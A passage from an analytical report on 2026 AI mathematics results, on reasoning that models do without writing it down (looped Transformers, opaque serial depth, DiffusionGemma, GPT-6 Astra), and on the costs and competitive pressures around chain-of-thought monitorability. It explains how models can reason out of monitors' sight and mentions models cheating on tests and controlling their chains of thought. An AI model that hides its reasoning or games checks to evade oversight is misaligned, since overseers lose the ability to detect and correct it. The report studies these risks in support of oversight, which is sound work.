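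Huang and Yang (2025) showed that an outer loop could do the same for models that were not good enough alone. Their pipeline prompts a model to write and improve a proof, then uses a different prompt to have the same model look for errors. The model corrects the proof using the error report, and the pipeline accepts a proof only after it passes five checks in a row. If serious errors persist, the pipeline starts again. It solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Without it, the three models scored between 21% and 38%, even when Huang and Yang took the best of 32 attempts at each problem.

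Here the outer loop did much more than select among finished answers, because the models could fix the faults of each version in the next. It also needed no formal checker. The models apparently found errors in a proof more reliably than they avoided making them.

In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had achieved perfect scores, AFP reported. Readers cannot tell from a score alone whether a system used an outer loop, long written reasoning or both.

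### Problems that one model solved

In research mathematics, some of the most striking results of 2026 came from models without an elaborate harness. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor "scaffolded to search through proof strategies".

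OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, so the model did at least part of the search in writing. The announcement does not give the cost or the number of attempts. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of inference compute, which suggests that a single attempt could easily fail.

Three months later, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an early version of its Astra model on subjects ranging from sphere packing to the theory behind some new forms of encryption. At the prices OpenAI charged for its Sol model, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000, or about $200 per solution. People then used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model later translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI does not state how many runs each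 solution took.

The low price may also exclude most of the cost of the search. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not disclose how many or what those attempts cost. If OpenAI had failed on nine problems for each one it solved, at the same cost per problem, each result would have cost $2,000.

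With a larger release in October, OpenAI disclosed how many problems its model had tried. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model tried roughly 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Even if every manuscript settled a different problem, the model failed on more than four fifths of the problems. Most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI has described the Pro version of GPT-5 as using parallel test-time compute, so this thinking may include an outer loop that customers don't see.

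Trying many problems is a form of search, though it is easy to miss when each solution comes from a single model. OpenAI gave a model thousands of open questions and published the answers that worked, much as a script might sample many patches for one bug and keep one that works. Unlike the script, OpenAI did not have to retry a problem the model failed to solve, because solving any of the others was also worthwhile.

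### Problems that took a team

Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies the generate-and-verify loop to research. One part of the system proposes a solution, a second looks for errors and a third revises it, in ordinary language. DeepMind ran it on 700 of Erdős's open problems and reported that it had solved four open questions autonomously. Gai and colleagues describe both Aletheia and Huang and Yang's pipeline as simple loops that keep a set of candidate solutions, extend them and discard those that fail checks. They find it puzzling that models capable of such mathematics benefit so much from a simple strategy imposed from outside.

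In August 2026, Anthropic described a less rigid arrangement. A staff member who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments.

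The two sessions did not prove the Riemann hypothesis, but they raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. They used 31 million output tokens in total. The staff member mostly offered encouragement, so Claude decided what to try and how to divide the work. Two Anthropic mathematicians examined the finished argument while Claude and another employee translated it into Lean. The released record includes the files in which an agent did its visible thinking, but Anthropic notes that it omits the model's private reasoning.

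In September, OpenAI used a far larger team of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate with each other. Some groups tried to prove that smooth flows stay smooth, and others that they can break down. On a related problem in which the fluid has no friction, nearly 100 agents found a breakdown in about 50 hours.

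OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result. They encouraged the groups to explore different approaches and later used Codex to collect the most useful insights and pass them between groups. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group with about 10,000 agents working at once proved that a breakdown can occur.

The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens, which would take one agent 41 years to write at 100 tokens a second. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That is more than the $1 million prize for the problem. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would have cost $15 million at public GPT-6 Astra prices. At those prices, the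 work on Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million and the work on the zeta function about $1,550.

Training and search both contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much each contributed. The model was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with a further-trained version during the search. No one has reported whether the new version could have found the proof with 100 agents, or the old one with 10,000. People also helped select among approaches by deciding which problem deserved more agents and what the groups should learn from one another.

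### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026, is the best-known of these results and the hardest to classify. Alpöge had already used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then supplied many of the decisive ideas and "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end. The timeline begins with a related result from OpenAI on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so the proof also drew on what another company's system had found.

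This was a collaboration between a person and a model, but the passages Mowshowitz quotes don't show whether Claude worked in one long session, as a team of agents or inside an outer loop, how many tokens it used, or what the work cost. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power went into the proof.

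*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day. Nobody could have written that much valid code without running a checker many times, so a loop of checking and revising very probably helped to write out the proof. We don't know whether this loop also helped to find the argument.

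The accounts of these five results can be summarised as follows:

| Result in 2026 | What searched | Reported scale or cost | When Lean came in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances, May | One general model, attempts not stated | Not stated | No Lean proof mentioned |
| Ten results, August | One general model, attempts not stated | About $2,000, failures not disclosed | Afterwards |
| Zeros of the zeta function, August | About 60 agents in the second session | 31 million output tokens | Afterwards |
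| Navier–Stokes, September | About 10,000 agents, with staff directing groups | 130 billion output tokens, millions of dollars | Afterwards, for 17 hours |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Alpöge and Claude, set-up not stated | Not disclosed | Proof released in Lean |

### Why the proof checker came last

None of these accounts describes an outer loop that found a proof by generating candidates and using Lean to choose among them. Most of the scoring that guided the search came from people, numerical experiments, and other agents that read the arguments.

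The kind of score probably explains much of this. In circle packing, every valid candidate gets a number, so a loop can detect slight improvements and build on them. A proof checker only accepts or rejects. It can confirm that an individual step is valid, as it did for AlphaProof, but a valid step may lead nowhere. It also needs the argument in complete detail, which a mathematician or model still exploring a vague idea doesn't have. At that stage, a reader who can say "this part looks wrong, but the approach is promising" gives more guidance, even if sometimes mistaken.

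Running a model in a loop with a proof checker works very well once the argument is known. In August 2026, Claude agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days. Anthropic built a new harness for the job, in which agents working in parallel wrote intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond one line stating the theorem. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents started with the broad outline of a working proof.

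Formal checking has also become far less laborious. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to translate OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper into Lean. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours. Cook compares human labour with elapsed time, and many copies of the model may have worked at once, so the saving in money is uncertain.

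Cook expects the same methods to be useful outside mathematics, for example to verify that a set of security policies is consistent. Such work could then have an exact scorer, which would make large outer loops more attractive. Somebody would still have to state correctly what the proof should establish, since a proof that two security policies never contradict each other does not show that either is a good policy.

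## Reasoning that is never written down

The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem wrote 130 billion tokens, and OpenAI's staff could in principle read every one. Models work through long problems in text because engineers build them that way, but several newer designs let a model follow a line of reasoning without writing any of it down.

### Why a standard model has to write

A standard Transformer needs its written reasoning as working memory because each token passes through a fixed number of layers. If each layer can do one step of a calculation, a 60-layer network needs at least nine passes to do 500 steps that each depend on the one before, and it has to write a token at the end of each pass.

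The model keeps its activations for earlier tokens, and later tokens can draw on them. But each layer can use only what the layers below it computed, so the written token is the only route from the last layer back to the first. Gai and colleagues' theorem that some loops cannot be absorbed in one pass depends on the same limit.

A written token passes very little information to the next step. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), Google's small model Gemma 3 1B chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token carries at most 18 bits. The activations behind it consist of 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits. A design that passed on the activations instead could preserve about a thousand times as much information.

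### Designs that get round the limit

A looped Transformer runs each token through the same layers several times before producing any output, a technique also called recurrent depth. Raschka, who has written a book on building reasoning models, explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026. Nanbeige uses its 22 layers twice, so each token gets 44 layers of processing with only 22 layers of weights.

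Looping saves memory for weights, but the second pass takes as much arithmetic as 22 extra layers, and the model has to store a second set of activations. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass improved the model only slightly and made training slower and less stable.

*SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that Raschka summarises, compared ordinary models with looped ones that were narrowed so that both kinds used about the same computation per token, the same number of weights and the same memory for stored activations. It estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well. Kahn (2026), *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, mentions studies where looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. *SMELT*'s smaller figures are a better guide to what a developer would save, because Kahn does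 not name those studies and *SMELT* compared models with similar computing and memory requirements.

Looping is closer to thinking for longer than to learning more. In another paper Raschka describes, reusing layers improved a model's results on multi-step mathematics but hardly changed how much it could memorise. If the number of loops varies during training, whoever runs the model can choose the number later. Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 3.5 billion weights this way, with two initial layers, four looped ones and two final ones. With 64 loops, each token passes through 260 layers, although the model stores only eight. On a test of everyday common sense, the benefit levelled off after about eight loops, but results in mathematics and programming continued to improve for longer.

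Meta's Coconut, from 2024, lets a model reason without writing tokens. It feeds the last layer's activations, called a continuous thought, straight back into the first layer. Each continuous thought needs about as much computation as a written token, so Coconut saves compute only when a model can reach the answer in fewer steps.

The full-bandwidth Transformer, from August 2026, writes a token as usual but feeds the last layer's activations back in along with it. The model can therefore produce ordinary text while carrying on other computation that the text doesn't show. Raschka reports that a version with 1 billion weights wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but that this reduction disappeared after further training to follow instructions. The researchers did not test whether an ordinary model with more layers would have shortened its reasoning as much.

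Feeding activations back from one token to the next slows training, because a chip must finish each token of an existing text before starting the next instead of processing them all at once. The slowdown is smaller in reinforcement learning, where the model already writes one token at a time. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay from September 2026, argues that such designs become more practical as developers spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning.

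A decision about memory can also turn a limited loop into an unlimited one. Developers may want a looped model's passes to share one set of stored activations. With some forms of sharing, a token's first pass can use what an earlier token's last pass computed, so the calculation can continue from token to token without going through text. Nanbeige's developers tried a form of sharing that halved the memory for stored activations, but the model performed worse and they did not release that version.

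### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much step-by-step computation a system can do between points that people can read. The paper treats the computation as a circuit of simple operations, most of which combine two numbers. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that does not pass through a readable point, such as a written token. The definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same result. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so published figures are upper limits.

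Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

1. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result, which makes two operations.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights, all at the same time, which counts as one. Adding four numbers in pairs takes two more, and applying the function takes another, which makes four.
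3. The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way but applies no function, which makes three.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If the network's output went straight back in as its next input, ten rounds would have a depth of 90. If each output were instead a word that people could read, the depth would stay at 9 no matter how many rounds the network ran.

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published their own version of the measure on the organisation's blog in September 2026 and as a paper in November. For a standard Transformer, they give the approximation

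depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations per token in each layer, S is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. Consider a model with 60 layers, 8,192 activations per token and a text of about a million tokens. Each layer contributes 52 + 20 + 17 = 89, for a total of 5,340. Doubling the width adds only 4 per layer, and doubling the length of the text adds 1. Changing the design has a far larger effect:

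| How the example model reasons | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| Writes tokens, however many | 5,340 |
| Runs all its layers four times per token | 21,000 |
| Has 1,000 continuous thoughts before answering | 5.3 million |
| Feeds activations back through 100,000 written tokens | 530 million |

Some designs that use less computation also reduce depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that automatically calculates upper limits on a model's depth. The limit was 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case 11 billion. It was 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model that uses about as many weights per token.

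All these figures depend on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, and considering what training rewarded. Redwood's version uses a rule that developers can apply before training. A point counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human material there, such as text or code, and developers have neither added new kinds of output nor trained the model to use its tokens as a code for something else. Under this rule, a chain of thought still counts as readable even if reinforcement learning turns it into gibberish. So low depth means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but people may not be able to understand those tokens.

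The two versions also count operations differently. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 4,490 by the first count and at most 1,954 by the second, so only figures counted the same way can be compared.

Depth has grown slowly by Redwood's measure. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. They find that depth rises with about the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, that number rises with the square root of training compute, so depth rises with the eighth root of training compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year and double in about three and a half years. Looping every layer twice would double depth in a single release, and using 1,000 continuous thoughts would increase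 it as much as about 34 years of growth at that rate.

The measure is sometimes too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because each layer repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers. These operations use nothing the model has learned, so they could hardly contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition.

### One model with two depths

Whether the reasoning of Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma counts as written down depends heavily on what we treat as readable. The model starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 rounds. It usually needs only 12 to 16 rounds, while an ordinary model would need 256 passes to write the same amount. Each round takes more arithmetic than an ordinary pass, but fewer passes have to run in sequence.

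Each round hands the next a draft in ordinary tokens and, for every position, a list of numbers that blends the tokens the model considers likely. People can read the draft but not the numbers. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated the depth both ways:

| Model | Depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, the ordinary counterpart | 21,235 | 1 |
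| DiffusionGemma, if the numbers count as readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they do not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The highest figure assumes all 48 rounds, so in normal use it would be about a third as large.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the numbers could count as readable by restricting them to the eight most likely tokens at each position, or to tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. Most of the tokens above 3% were guesses at the final text, at the same position or nearby. Engels and colleagues also found that an observer could learn roughly as much from DiffusionGemma's written reasoning as from Gemma 4's.

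This is good evidence that the model was not doing long stretches of hidden reasoning between rounds. It is weaker evidence about how the model reached its answers, because in each round a later word can change an earlier one, and the drafts, though readable, do not show why the words changed. Engels and colleagues warn that the result depends on DiffusionGemma's design, which pushes the numbers towards the model's representations of real tokens, and that heavy reinforcement learning could make a future model's numbers much harder to interpret. Under Redwood's rule, DiffusionGemma counts as deep whatever such tests find, because it did not learn to produce those numbers from human material.

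### What models can do without writing

Depth measures how much computation a design allows without writing any of it down. Researchers test what a model can do with that computation by making it answer immediately. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) did this with tasks that take people different amounts of time, and estimated the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. For GPT-5.5, this was about 3 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under a minute to an hour.

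The essay on Astra's architecture, whose author worked on that research, reports that doubling this time took a model only about 1.3 times as many layers. The author is not very confident in the number and expects reused layers to help less than new ones. But if the number is even roughly right, a modest increase in depth matters a good deal.

Researchers later gave 37 of the same test sets to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, too high for the method to give a sensible estimate. The unadjusted estimate for short answers was two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets that Astra had nearly mastered gave 9 minutes. They think the true figure is between 8 minutes and an hour, but this range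 depends heavily on an untested assumption.

The scores themselves are more informative:

| Test, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets. It still failed most of the sudoku and KenKen puzzles, which people often solve by trying a number, following the consequences and going back when they reach a contradiction. This suggests that Astra improved more at recognising or calculating things quickly than at long searches inside its activations, though the scores can't prove it.

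Depth also doesn't fully measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. When the researchers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition problem, Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but each extra token gives the network another set of activations to compute with. The network can therefore do more work in parallel while hardly lengthening the longest chain of steps.

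### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

About two days before OpenAI released Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth and that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the model's written reasoning legible. OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra is a looped Transformer.

Several safety researchers told Kahn they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. If a leading company made looping normal, its rivals might adopt it and go further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", other companies might. According to TNW (2026), people on both sides of the dispute had worked on the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety.

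OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If Pachocki counts depth in roughly the way Redwood does, this rules out a design that feeds activations back through thousands of tokens. Astra could still be substantially deeper than the models it replaced. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's previous models were as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

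Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on Redwood's measure, pointed out that OpenAI might also have made the number of loops adjustable and set it low. If Astra was trained with varying numbers of loops, like the model of Geiping and colleagues, OpenAI could make it reason for longer without writing anything down, just by changing a setting. An ordinary model would need extra layers, which would mean training it again.

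Published models give some reason to doubt that developers will increase the number of loops very far. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that the number of loops has fallen as looped models have grown. Geiping's model averaged 32 loops in training, ByteDance's Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion weights, uses two. An AI model drafted the essay's survey of these models, and the essay's author had not read most of the papers. None of the models is close to Astra in capability, so the best number of loops for a leading model may be different.

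People also disagree about how much depth is safe. After consulting specialists in circuit complexity, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that a limit on depth gives little assurance unless it is very low. By that standard, a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's is only modestly reassuring, because ordinary models may already be deep enough to do a worrying amount of reasoning without writing it down.

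OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the decline serious at the launch, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping but doubts that looping explains why its written reasoning is shorter and less informative. More capable models often need fewer words because they make fewer mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to do about equally well, and few people would conclude from this that Sol is much harder to understand.

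*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published three days after Astra's release, attributes the decline to other causes: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, they have become better at controlling their own reasoning, and better pre-training has made them much more capable without written reasoning. The last explanation does not rule out a contribution from looping, because a deeper network would also make a model more capable without written reasoning.

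Some outside evidence fits a deeper network. On programs made of successive additions, with written reasoning switched off, Astra could handle chains about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times as long as GPT-4. But a network can do some additions in parallel, and better training may also have taught Astra to use its layers more efficiently. Comparing Astra with a version that differs only in its loops would be the direct way to settle the question, but nobody has published such a comparison.

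### What the customer pays for

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which Artificial Analysis (2026) put at two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. On Artificial Analysis's general index, Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 but cost $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable, and wrote 27,000 tokens, compared with 78,000. Astra scored six points higher than Sol on that index and cost about 60% more per task. On the coding index, it scored seven points higher than Sol, used a third as many tokens and cost about 15% more.

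OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries, but does not say how much of the reduction, if any, comes from looping. A company might want to move reasoning out of the text to reduce total computation. For example, if a new model did twice as much computation per token as the old one but wrote a third as many tokens, its total computation for writing would fall by a third. Much of the remaining computation would be unreadable, but customers would notice only that answers were cheaper or faster.

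If models stopped writing down their reasoning, customers would lose little that they can see now. OpenAI has hidden most of its models' reasoning from users since o1. Pachocki says this was mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning presentable, and secondarily to stop competitors from copying it. As Kahn notes, unwritten reasoning would be even harder to copy, which gives companies another commercial reason to prefer it. The company's own safety staff and outside investigators would lose the most, but they are not its paying customers.

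In Astra's case, however, OpenAI resisted some of the commercial pressure if The Information's report is right, using less looping than it could have to keep the reasoning legible. The savings measured in *SMELT* are modest, so a company that avoids looping probably gives up little at present. It may give up more if designs that feed activations back from token to token start to work well at large scale.

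Pachocki promised more details of Astra's architecture, but *An Alien Mind* gave none. In November, Redwood Research's researchers still had only the press reports and the comparison with GPT-4 as evidence. Outsiders therefore do not know whether Astra loops, how many times, whether OpenAI could raise the number, or how its depth compares with Sol's. Redwood has proposed that companies regularly publish such information and have it externally verified. Thinking Machines, a smaller rival, has already gone further by releasing Inkling 2 Mini, a looped Transformer with open weights, so anyone can count its loops. Artificial Analysis reported the release on 20 November. The model scored 20 on the index where Astra had scored 53 in September.

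## Whether competition will keep the search readable

A company that wants readable reasoning can use a smaller model and let it write more, but it pays for more inference. If the extra cost is small, companies may keep their models' search in text even under heavy competition. If the cost is large, they will probably need an outside reason to do so.

### What readable reasoning costs

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls this cost the "monitorability tax". To study it, OpenAI first had to measure how easy a model is to monitor. A monitor, usually another language model, reads what the model wrote or did and predicts something about its behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Some of OpenAI's 13 evaluations change the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can identify why the model's behaviour changed. Some use problems with only a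 few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. Others check whether the monitor can predict a property of the result, such as whether a program exploits a flaw in its tests.

The score is the share of cheating that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of honest work that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 20% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it clears none of the honest work.

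OpenAI then trained a family of models whose pre-training compute varied about a hundredfold. It trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match the performance of a larger one at low effort, and was easier to monitor. A larger network does more computation for each token, so more of its reasoning can stay in its activations instead of being written out.

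The tax can be expressed as the extra inference compute the smaller model needs to match the larger one's capability, or as the capability a company gives up, at equal inference compute, by not spending that compute on longer reasoning from the larger model. OpenAI describes the loss of capability as small and the gain in monitorability as large, but gives no single figure, and the size of the tax depends on which two models one compares.

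The cost rule from the section on training and search gives a rough idea of how the tax might grow. If training and search trade one for one, a company that starts at the level of training compute with the lowest total cost, halves it and makes up the difference with search pays 25% more in total. If it cuts training to a tenth, it pays about five times as much. A small step towards readable reasoning may therefore be cheap and a large one very expensive, though the rule doesn't predict how much more readable each step would make the reasoning.

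A company that already sells a smaller model may be able to keep the search readable at no extra cost. GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol to do about equally well, but it is still cheaper if each of its tokens costs less than about 56% as much to produce as one of Sol's.

OpenAI's experiment has several limits. The company trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's results differed noticeably from the pattern in the others, perhaps by chance. It measured capability in mathematics, science and coding, the same fields it had used for reinforcement learning, so the trade-off may differ on unfamiliar work. It also did not account for waiting time, which matters because a longer chain of reasoning usually takes longer to write.

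There may be cheaper ways to make a model readable. OpenAI found that it could monitor a model more accurately by asking a follow-up question, such as whether the model had used a hint, and reading the reasoning behind the reply. An operator who asks only when something looks suspicious pays for extra tokens on a few answers instead of all of them.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards reasoning that better helps an observer predict the output. In three models whose reasoning had become less informative, this restored most or all of the lost monitorability. It also made models with undamaged reasoning easier to monitor. A company pays for such a stage once, so on a heavily used model it could cost far less per answer than longer reasoning. But the training doesn't remove the model's ability to reason without writing the reasoning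 down.

### Why competition might favour unreadable systems

The writer Gwern Branwen made an early version of the case in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives people information or advice and leaves the decisions to them, while an agent AI acts for itself. Branwen argued that agents would win commercially because a person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive. Agents would also become more capable, because choosing what to compute, which data to learn from and which experiment to run is itself a kind of action that a system can learn to do well.

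The second argument, applied to the calendar script, is that a fixed rule of 100 patches wastes money on easy bugs and stops too soon on hard ones. A trained system could learn when to stop, when to try a different approach and when to ask for help. Programmers would then have less and less reason to write the loop themselves.

Events since 2016 mostly support Branwen on autonomy. Companies now sell agents that work for hours without approval, Anthropic has removed some of the planning stages its engineers had designed, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to direct its own helpers. But an agent can control its own search and still carry it out in readable text. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, learned to check its work and try alternatives in text. Branwen's argument explains why search might move out of code that people wrote, but it doesn't explain why search would also move out of the text.

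One such argument is that reasoning in tokens is inefficient. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* argues that a model must write many "glue tokens", such as "the" and "is", for each token that makes progress. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adds that a model loses much of the information in its activations whenever it reduces them to a word. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in activations instead of language.) Both points are correct, but neither has been decisive so far. Two years after Meta's Coconut showed how to feed activations back into a model, the leading models still write long passages of reasoning, and the best-controlled measurements of looped models show only modest savings.

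*Why OpenAI's Astra could make AI doom harder to prevent* argues that modest savings now could still lead to much more unwritten reasoning later. If companies can adjust how much a model reasons internally, competition may lead them to keep increasing it as long as that makes models more capable. The fear is reasonable, but the published looped models give it little support, since the larger ones have used fewer loops.

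Better pre-training is probably a stronger pressure. A model's perplexity measures how poorly it predicts text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models can do more without written reasoning if they have lower perplexity or certain changes to their architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of the link with perplexity.

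Every developer wants lower perplexity because it makes a model better at almost everything. By pursuing it, a company can make its models harder to monitor without adopting a new architecture or wanting to hide anything. A ban on looped Transformers wouldn't stop this, and a company that refused to improve its pre-training would soon fall behind.

Stopping competitors from copying is a weaker reason to abandon text. A smaller model can learn a great deal by imitating written reasoning, as DeepSeek showed with R1, but a company can keep that reasoning on its own servers, as OpenAI has largely done since o1.

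Keeping a model's written reasoning private may even help keep it faithful to how the model reaches its answers. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, declines to recommend publishing the reasoning, because public attention would pressure developers to make it look presentable. Reasoning that is never written down protects a company better than private written reasoning only if someone might steal the text from its servers.

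### Why readable systems might stay competitive

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was more hopeful in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He argued that agents built from language models are a comparatively safe route to powerful AI, because they can divide a task into steps that people can understand and supervise. For a given level of capability, he thought, a better agent built around a smaller model would be safer than a simpler agent built around a larger one. Such agents would also reduce the advantage of training a system directly on final outcomes, a method that gives people less control over how the system reaches them.

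In OpenAI's experiment, smaller models with longer reasoning were easier to monitor, which supports a closely related claim. Language-model agents have also become a major commercial product, and they still plan and use tools largely in text. However, companies built better agents and larger or better-trained models at the same time, rather than holding capability fixed, and they made reinforcement learning on outcomes a standard part of training. As models improved, engineers removed some human-designed steps, though many of the agents' own steps remain readable.

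So far, customers have mostly bought systems without seeing the model's reasoning, even though seeing it could help them audit decisions and find faults. A business that uses a coding agent can read the commands the agent ran, the files it changed and the test results, which are often enough to find a fault. Companies that sell agents therefore have a commercial reason to keep an agent's actions visible, but much less reason to show its reasoning.

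Developers need readable reasoning more than their customers do. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use, and says it has so far relied partly on written reasoning. A developer that can't tell why a model's score rose may waste an expensive training run on a model that has learned to cheat. These are business reasons to accept some monitorability tax, but a developer can cut back on monitoring when a rival is about to release a better model.

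The technical case for reasoning in text is that hard problems require it. Korbak (2025) adds in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that models have difficulty leaving information out of their reasoning, even when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported evidence for this. By November, however, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over their chains of thought.

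### What the UK's AI Security Institute found

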